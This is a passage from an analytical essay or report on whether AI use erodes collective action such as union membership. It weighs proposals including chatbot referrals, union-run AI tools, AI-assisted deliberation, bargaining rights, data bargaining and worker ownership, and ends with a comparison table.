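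Comparing users with non-users would not be enough to show whether AI use affects support for regulation, because the two groups differ in age, income and education. Suppose 60% of younger adults and 80% of older adults support a law on AI testing, whether or not they use AI. If the two age groups are the same size, and 80% of younger adults but only 30% of older adults use AI, then about 65% of users support the law, compared with 76% of non-users. Age explains the whole gap in this example, but the gap could be misread as evidence that AI makes people oppose regulation. Education could bias the result the other way if graduates are more likely both to use AI and to favour regulation.

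Researchers can adjust for these differences, but people who already like AI are also more likely to use it. No survey so far has settled whether using AI makes people less willing to support rules for it, let alone less willing to campaign.

Trials that pay people to stop using AI could provide better evidence. At the end of such a trial, researchers could show all participants a real petition for AI testing and invite them to a local meeting about it. If people who had kept using AI were as likely to sign as those who had stopped, but less likely to attend the meeting, the researchers would have found a loss of participation that an opinion poll would miss.

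## Proposals to protect collective action, and the evidence for them

Some proposals would give AI users more contact with each other, or more reason to join an organisation. Others would protect people's leverage even if membership fell. Nobody has tested any of them by measuring whether people who use AI stay in unions or go to meetings, so the evidence comes from small pilots, older laws and experiments on related questions.

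### Chatbots that send people to each other

The easiest proposal to carry out is to change chatbots' replies. When a carer asks about unsafe staffing, a chatbot could explain her rights and then suggest asking her colleagues whether they are worried too, or contacting a union. She would still get her advice from AI, but it would be less likely to lead her away from other people, which is the problem described in the argument's third claim.

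In a 2026 article with the same title as their earlier chapter, *AI Individualism*, Brandtzaeg and colleagues call for "hybrid social design" that would blend human and AI relationships in socially responsible ways, though they offer this more as an aim than as a design. After a study with 24 participants, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that designers think too much about users' immediate experience and too little about what happens between users and other people over time.

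AI companies' own rules partly protect collective action. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes a rule called "Respect real-world ties". It bars the assistant from any relationship that undermines a user's desire for human ones. In one example, a user feels like giving up on friends who never understand him. The assistant should suggest telling them how he feels or talking to someone else he trusts, rather than agree that people let you down and offer its own company.

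OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 to encourage contact with real people when a user treats it as a main source of emotional support. According to Search Engine Journal, the company found 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its standard. It measured only the replies, not whether users went on to contact other people.

These rules cover friends, family and professionals, not organisations. On legal questions, the *Model Spec* tells the assistant to give information and, where appropriate, recommend a licensed professional. The assistant could therefore suggest that a carer see a lawyer without ever mentioning a union.

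Laws on companion chatbots require even less. Neither New York's nor California's requires a chatbot to mention clubs, unions or neighbours. New York's law, in force since November 2025, makes companies respond to signs of suicidal thoughts by referring users to crisis services, and remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California's, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide and makes companies remind children to take breaks.

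There is some evidence that AI models treat people as individuals unless a user asks for something else. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (Ceresa and Ceresa, 2026) looked for patterns in models' internal activity that correspond to ideas such as honesty or a person's role in a community, and measured how strongly each pattern appeared when a model processed ordinary dilemmas. One model scored 0.707 for honesty and −0.047 for civic role, the latter indicating a slight lean towards treating people as individuals. A newer model scored 0.905 for honesty but no better on civic ideas.

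Those models were small and are now old, and a score for internal activity doesn't show that a model gives bad advice. A more direct test would give the leading chatbots a thousand common problems from work and home, and count how many replies mention colleagues, neighbours or an organisation.

Many users would object to a chatbot that kept sending them to meetings. Someone who asks about a payslip wants the number explained. Unions also take political sides, and a company that steered a billion people towards them would be using the kind of power that worries its critics. The *Model Spec* forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda.

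But the same rule counts leaving out relevant viewpoints as steering. If a worker asks what she can do about unpaid overtime, a union may be one of her main options, so a reply that omits it is not neutral either. The chatbot could list the union alongside the personnel department, the labour inspectorate and a lawyer, and drop the subject if she isn't interested. Britain's Employment Rights Act 2025 similarly requires employers to tell workers that they have a right to join a union, but doesn't require them to recommend joining.

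This answer works less well when a user only wants an email written, because she hasn't asked for options. Even-handed referrals would also help groups on every side, so they would support collective action without necessarily strengthening control over AI. For example, a resident who asks about a planned data centre might hear of both a campaign against it and the electricians' union that wants to build it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company intends to optimise replies for users' benefit, not for revenue. A good test of this would be how its model responds to a user who asks how to stop one of OpenAI's own data centres.

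### Agents that work for a group

An agent could take instructions from a tenants' association instead of from one tenant. It might collect complaints, find that 40 flats have the same faulty boiler and draft a single demand to the landlord. This would make it easier to take part, and the association could offer its members something a personal agent could not. In simulations, separate agents shared scarce resources much better when they followed common rules or a leader, but researchers had set the rules.

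Experiments with people suggest that it matters how much the AI does for them. *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI* (Shirado, 2025) lists several that Shirado and his colleagues have run. In a 2017 experiment, groups solved a colour-matching puzzle faster when they were joined by a few bots that sometimes made random moves.

In another, from 2023, 150 pairs of people drove small robot cars towards each other by remote control, and each driver had to decide whether to give way. Drivers whose cars braked automatically gave way more often. When the cars steered automatically to avoid collisions, drivers stopped taking turns and hardly talked, even when they could. This continued after the researchers switched off the automatic steering. A driving game is very different from a tenants' meeting, but an agent that settled every dispute between neighbours might also leave them with less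 practice at compromise.

Who pays for an agent will affect whom it serves. For social media, Weyl and colleagues propose that communities as well as individuals pay subscriptions. The platform would then give more prominence to posts that a community's members agree on, or that represent their disagreements fairly. Rich communities could buy more prominence, so Weyl and colleagues would subsidise poor and new ones. An AI company whose paying customers included unions and congregations would have a similar reason to serve groups. Brandtzaeg asks which kinds of AI should be public goods, and wants AI that strengthens schools, public health systems and local communities. A council could pay for an agent that any residents' group could use, although residents might hesitate to use it to plan a campaign against the council.

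### Unions that use AI themselves

At a workshop on AI, the TUC asked how people would see the value of joining a union once a phone could give them convincing advice. A union can respond by improving its own advice. This response relies on the first claim, that organisations keep members by meeting their needs.

NASUWT, a British teachers' union, has piloted a chatbot on one of its advice pages. Teachers can usually call only at lunchtime or after school, so the union's advisers get many calls at once. The chatbot answers simple questions about working conditions, using only text the union has already approved, and leaves individual cases to trained staff. The developers worked with the union's contact centre to cover things an adviser would notice, such as signs that a teacher might be facing bullying.

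A union's chatbot can replace a conversation with a representative, just as ChatGPT can, but the union would at least know what its members were asking. If 40 teachers in one district asked about the same unpaid duty, the union could send an organiser. It would need to count questions without recording names, because some teachers would not want it to know what they had asked. The TUC workshop also discussed rewriting union websites so that general chatbots draw on them, which might reach workers who have never thought of joining a union.

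PCS, the civil service union, used AI to train representatives. After a course on recruiting, a representative can practise on a chatbot that plays a colleague who has not joined the union, and then get feedback based on the course. The TUC reports that nine representatives tried a prototype and all saw value in it. One, who had "social hurdles to get over", wanted more support than a course alone could give.

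The approval of nine people does not show that the tool brings in members. PCS could give it to half of its newly trained representatives and compare how many people each half had recruited a year later. If each representative normally recruited four people and the tool raised that to five, about 70 representatives in each half might be enough to detect the difference. The union would need more if a few representatives did most of the recruiting.

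The practice tool runs on OpenAI's models, so the union depends on a company it may want to confront. PCS has an agreement that OpenAI will not train on the conversations, and the tool's developers have released the code, so another union could connect it to a different model. Money is a harder problem. The TUC says that no union has money to spare for licences that prove not to be worth it, and that most lack specialist staff.

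### AI that helps a group agree

The Gezi Park protesters gathered in large numbers but had no way to agree on a response to the government. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help groups agree, and published their results in *Science* in 2024.

Each member of a small group writes down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. An AI drafts many group statements, predicts how each person would rank them and picks one by a simulated vote. The participants criticise the draft and the AI revises it. Across experiments with more than 5,700 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points. The revised statements also gave dissenters' criticisms more weight than the dissenters' share of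 the group would imply.

The preference was modest, since 50% would have meant no preference, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The machine does not check facts or keep people on the subject. Participants wrote to the AI and never talked to each other, so they missed the face-to-face conversation that greatly increased cooperation in Ostrom's experiments. Agreeing on a statement also doesn't commit anyone to act on it, so union members might all approve a text about AI and still not go on strike.

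Such tools are most useful where someone can act on the result. In 2015 Taiwan's government used Polis, a simpler program that groups people by opinion, to find points on which Uber's supporters and critics agreed, and it included several of them in its rules on ride-hailing. AI could also help people who find public argument difficult. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) summarises one researcher's work on how deliberation favours people who already know the right vocabulary, and how AI could turn others' everyday experience into clear arguments. Branch meetings have the same problem, and a shy member might benefit more from AI that helps with a speech than from AI that replaces the meeting.

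### Stronger rights to bargain

Proposals to change American labour law mainly aim to reduce the drawbacks of joining a union and increase what members can win. In November 2026, the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, published *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and others. The paper argues that workers know best how AI affects their jobs, and that unions let them turn this knowledge into protections. It supports the PRO Act, a bill that would fine employers who illegally punish workers for organising. The Economic Policy Institute estimated in 2019 that employers faced charges of breaking the law in about 40% of union election campaigns, so the risk of illegal punishment is a major drawback of joining.

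The PRO Act would also reduce free riding by letting unions and employers agree that everyone a contract covers must help pay for it, even in right-to-work states. It would protect workers' leverage by stopping employers from permanently replacing strikers. The House of Representatives passed the bill in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate did not. On 3 December 2026, the AFL-CIO's legislative director spent more than two hours defending it against Republican lawmakers (Gruenberg 2026, *AFL-CIO's Calemine defends PRO Act vs GOP union-bashing*).

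An earlier programme, the Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, deals with AI more directly. American employers must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions but can make some business decisions alone, and a company may argue that buying an AI system is one of those decisions. The programme calls for Congress to clarify workers' right to bargain about AI. It would also require employers to disclose how they monitor staff and automate decisions, which would help workers on personalised pay who cannot see what their colleagues earn. Employers would be banned from monitoring union activity and from using AI to dismiss people without human involvement.

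Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* cites Deutsche Telekom as evidence that strong worker rights change how a company uses AI. German works councils, which employees elect, can block technology that monitors staff until the employer reaches an agreement with them. The study describes the company's AI as complementing workers' skills. It is impossible to tell from one company how much of this was due to the law, and German rights are much stronger than anything Congress is considering.

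Bargaining's biggest weakness as a remedy is that few Americans have a union to bargain for them. Unions represent about 36% of workers in education and libraries but only 1.1% in finance, according to Axios. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance* urges unions to organise where AI will affect the most work and membership is lowest, but those are also the places where unions have found it hardest to recruit.

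### Bargaining for a whole industry

Sectoral bargaining would set standards for an entire industry instead of one workplace at a time, so it would cover workers even where union membership is low. A bank clerk without a union could then have the same protection from AI surveillance as one whose colleagues had bargained for it. The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that high union membership alone has sometimes not been enough to protect workers when technology changed.

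Several states and cities have tried something similar, according to OnLabor's *Labor Day 2.0*. A 2023 California law created a council for fast-food workers and gave them a minimum wage of $20 an hour. Massachusetts voters decided in 2024 to let app drivers bargain across the whole industry.

Courts have long held that the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on private-sector unions, bars states from making many of their own labour rules. Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* proposes that Congress lift this restriction so states can make rules for bargaining with several employers at once over AI. The Center for Labor and a Just Economy (2026), at Harvard, has written a model law that states could first use for workers the federal act doesn't cover. California and New York have passed laws that would let them take over the federal labour board's role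 if it stops functioning, but federal judges have blocked most of both laws for now.

Sectoral bargaining could make free riding worse, because workers would get the industry's standards whether or not they joined a union. Only about one in ten French employees belongs to a union, yet collective agreements cover nearly all of them. Finland's agreements also kept their coverage while its unions shrank. Sectoral bargaining can protect these standards when membership falls, although a government can stop extending agreements to everyone, but it does little to keep membership from falling. Massachusetts partly deals with this by requiring a union to collect signatures from 25% of active drivers before it can bargain for them all, so organisers still have to talk to thousands of people.

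Neither kind of bargaining stops an employer from using AI to break a strike. Since June 2025 Canada has banned most replacement workers in banks, railways and other federally regulated industries. But parliament wrote the law with human replacements in mind, and it is unclear whether a bank could legally use AI to do the strikers' work. Anthropic includes a related idea in its published rules for Claude. It notes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people's cooperation, and it asks Claude to refuse to help with them, as a soldier or official might. The rule is intended for coups and rigged elections and doesn't address strikebreaking, such as an insurer using Claude to process claims during a strike.

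Better labour law would also govern only part of AI. A contract can limit surveillance at a warehouse without affecting how a laboratory tests a dangerous model. Labour and AI safety groups may still work together. In 2026, more than 40 organisations, led by labour groups, asked Congress to put workers at the centre of federal AI law. Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) notes that the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, added its name later.

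### Benefits that come with membership

If AI makes a union's advice less valuable, governments could give people another reason to join by letting unions run publicly subsidised unemployment insurance or training funds, as the Ghent countries do. Matthew Dimick, a legal scholar, proposed an American version in 2012, but no state has tried it.

The worker in the earlier example left her union because membership cost her $400 and AI had cut the advantage of its services to $300. Suppose members also get subsidised insurance worth $120 to her. Joining then gains her $0.20 + $300 + $120 − $400, or $20.20, so she rejoins. But if an independent fund gets the same subsidy, she can have the insurance without the union, and membership would again leave her $99.80 worse off. The independent fund YTK had roughly this effect on Finnish unions.

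So the government would have to reserve the subsidy for membership organisations, and people who dislike unions would reasonably complain about paying for them. One answer is to let any organisation run the benefits if its members elect its officers. A church or a drivers' association could then qualify, but a commercial insurer like those that competed with Britain's lodges could not.

Some American business leaders would separate benefits from organisations altogether. Leadership Now Project's *Business Plan for America* proposes portable benefits, such as health insurance and pensions that a worker keeps when she changes jobs. She could then leave a bad employer more easily, giving her some individual bargaining power. But portable benefits would give her no reason to join an organisation unless unions were among the providers.

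Members who join for insurance may do little else for the union. The evidence from Ghent systems is good on whether benefits bring in members and dues, but much weaker on whether those members will attend meetings or go on strike.

### Bargaining over data

AI companies may need people's information even after they need less human work. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Nicholas Vincent, Matthew Prewitt and Hanlin Li propose that the people who produce this information bargain over it together. This could give them leverage over AI companies, and would also create new organisations for people to join.

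Information is cheap because anyone can copy it for almost nothing. Vincent, Prewitt and Li think AI makes this worse by letting companies extract more from whatever is public, with those that have the most money gaining most. They suggest that journalists, researchers or patients pool their data and appoint a representative they trust. The group would block AI companies from collecting the data without permission, and its representative would negotiate payment, limits on how companies use the data and a duty to report on that use. Researchers would estimate how much the data improves a model so the group could recognise a good offer.

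An example with invented figures shows why specialists would need to act together. Suppose a company wants medical case notes to train a model, and 10,000 specialists hold such notes with their patients' consent. The company needs notes from 6,000 of them, which would be worth $60 million to it. If it offers $500 each to the first 6,000 who sign, a specialist who refuses will probably get nothing, because others will sign. The company then pays $3 million in total. If all 10,000 bargain together, they can ask for up to $6,000 each, or for a say in how the company uses the model.

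In the United States, such a group might be breaking the law. Employees can bargain over wages together, but antitrust law treats freelance writers or doctors in private practice as separate businesses, and businesses that agree on a price can face prosecution. Vincent, Prewitt and Li want regulators to create a "safe harbor", a clear statement that such groups are legal. They also suggest that states could give some protection, since antitrust law makes exceptions for arrangements that a state authorises and supervises. They concede that very large groups could become cartels.

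Their paper reports no trial, but there are precedents. American songwriters have pooled their rights through a body called ASCAP since 1914. The government sued it under antitrust law, and it has operated under a court order since 1941. A judge can now set the price when ASCAP and a broadcaster disagree. Since 2021, Australia has let small businesses bargain together without special permission.

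A buyer can also refuse to deal. When Canada passed a law in 2023 to make platforms pay for news, Google agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year, but Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there. AI companies could also refuse if they have enough old data, or can train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. They will still need fresh facts, such as today's news or this year's medical results. Vincent, Prewitt and Li add that groups could withhold some information and use it to test models, which would help regulators directly.

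Authors have already won money without any such organisation. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies. Lawyers brought the case on behalf of a class of authors, most of whom never had to meet or campaign. The settlement covered past copying and gave them no say over how the company trains its models in future.

### Shares in the machines

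Paolo Natali argues in *Who Should Own the Robots?*, published in The New Republic, that AI will remove many jobs before the people in them see themselves as workers with a common cause. A government cheque could replace their pay but not the identity that came with the work, so Natali wants them to own part of the capital that replaced them.

Ownership is meant to restore the leverage people lose when they can no longer strike. But a worker would need $1.5 million of shares paying 4% a year to replace a $60,000 salary, and those shares might not give her any control. Zuckerberg holds less than 15% of Meta's shares but more than half of the votes, because his shares carry extra votes. Even if every share carried one vote, a small shareholder would have the same reason as Olson's farmer to leave the effort to others. Workers would again need an organisation, this time to pool their shares.

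Alaska shows what can happen when people receive a payment they don't control. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut it by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Residents couldn't respond by withholding work or voting shares, but they could vote in elections, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised larger dividends. Legislators have still mostly refused to pay the full amount. A payment therefore leaves people with some leverage as long as elections matter, but probably less than they had as workers.

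Sweden came closer to combining payment with control. In 1976 its main union federation backed a plan by the economist Rudolf Meidner that would make large companies give union-controlled funds new shares worth 20% of their profits each year. A company that earned 10% of its value each year would hand over shares worth 2% of its value, and the funds would own half the company after about 35 years. Businesspeople organised against the plan, and about 75,000 people marched against it in Stockholm in 1983. Parliament adopted a much weaker version, and a right-wing government abolished the funds after the 1991 election.

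German workers have some control over their companies without needing to own shares. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, they elect half of the supervisory board, though the shareholders' side can break ties. In companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, they usually elect a third, and in smaller ones they generally have no seats. If a company replaced most of its staff with AI, it could therefore fall below these thresholds, and the remaining workers could lose some or all of their seats.

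The benefits of public ownership would not depend on having a job. But a government that relied on dividends from AI companies would have a reason to regulate them lightly, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear from taxes. *Worker's Rights*, a Kentucky candidate's platform published by Williams for KY, suggests a smaller step, in which employers would disclose what they gain from AI and share it through higher pay or shorter hours. Unions could negotiate the terms. This would keep the money tied to an organisation, but only people who still have a job would benefit.

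### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | What it acts on | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that mention colleagues and unions | People drifting away from organisations | OpenAI reports better replies to lonely users, but nobody has measured membership | Users may not want it, and it helps groups on every side |
| Agents that work for a group | Cost of taking part | Simulations and laboratory games | People must first agree on rules, and may lose practice at settling disputes |
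| Union chatbots and training tools | Value of membership | NASUWT's pilot and nine PCS representatives | No figures on recruitment, and little money |
| AI-assisted deliberation | Reaching a joint decision | Agreement rose by about 8 points in the Habermas Machine's trials | Agreement does not make anyone act |
| Stronger bargaining rights | Cost and risk of joining, and control of AI at work | AI clauses in union contracts, and Deutsche Telekom | Few Americans have a union, and the Senate has not passed the PRO Act |
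| Sectoral bargaining | Results where membership is low | Wide coverage in France and Finland | More free riding, and limits in federal law |
| Benefits tied to membership | Reason to join | Ghent countries | A rival can offer the same benefit, and members may do no more than pay |
| Bargaining over data | Leverage over AI companies | Songwriters' pooled rights, and Canada's news law | Antitrust law, and buyers who can walk away |
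| Worker or public ownership | Leverage after jobs disappear | Alaska's dividend and Sweden's funds | Small owners have little control, and governments can cut payments or abolish funds |
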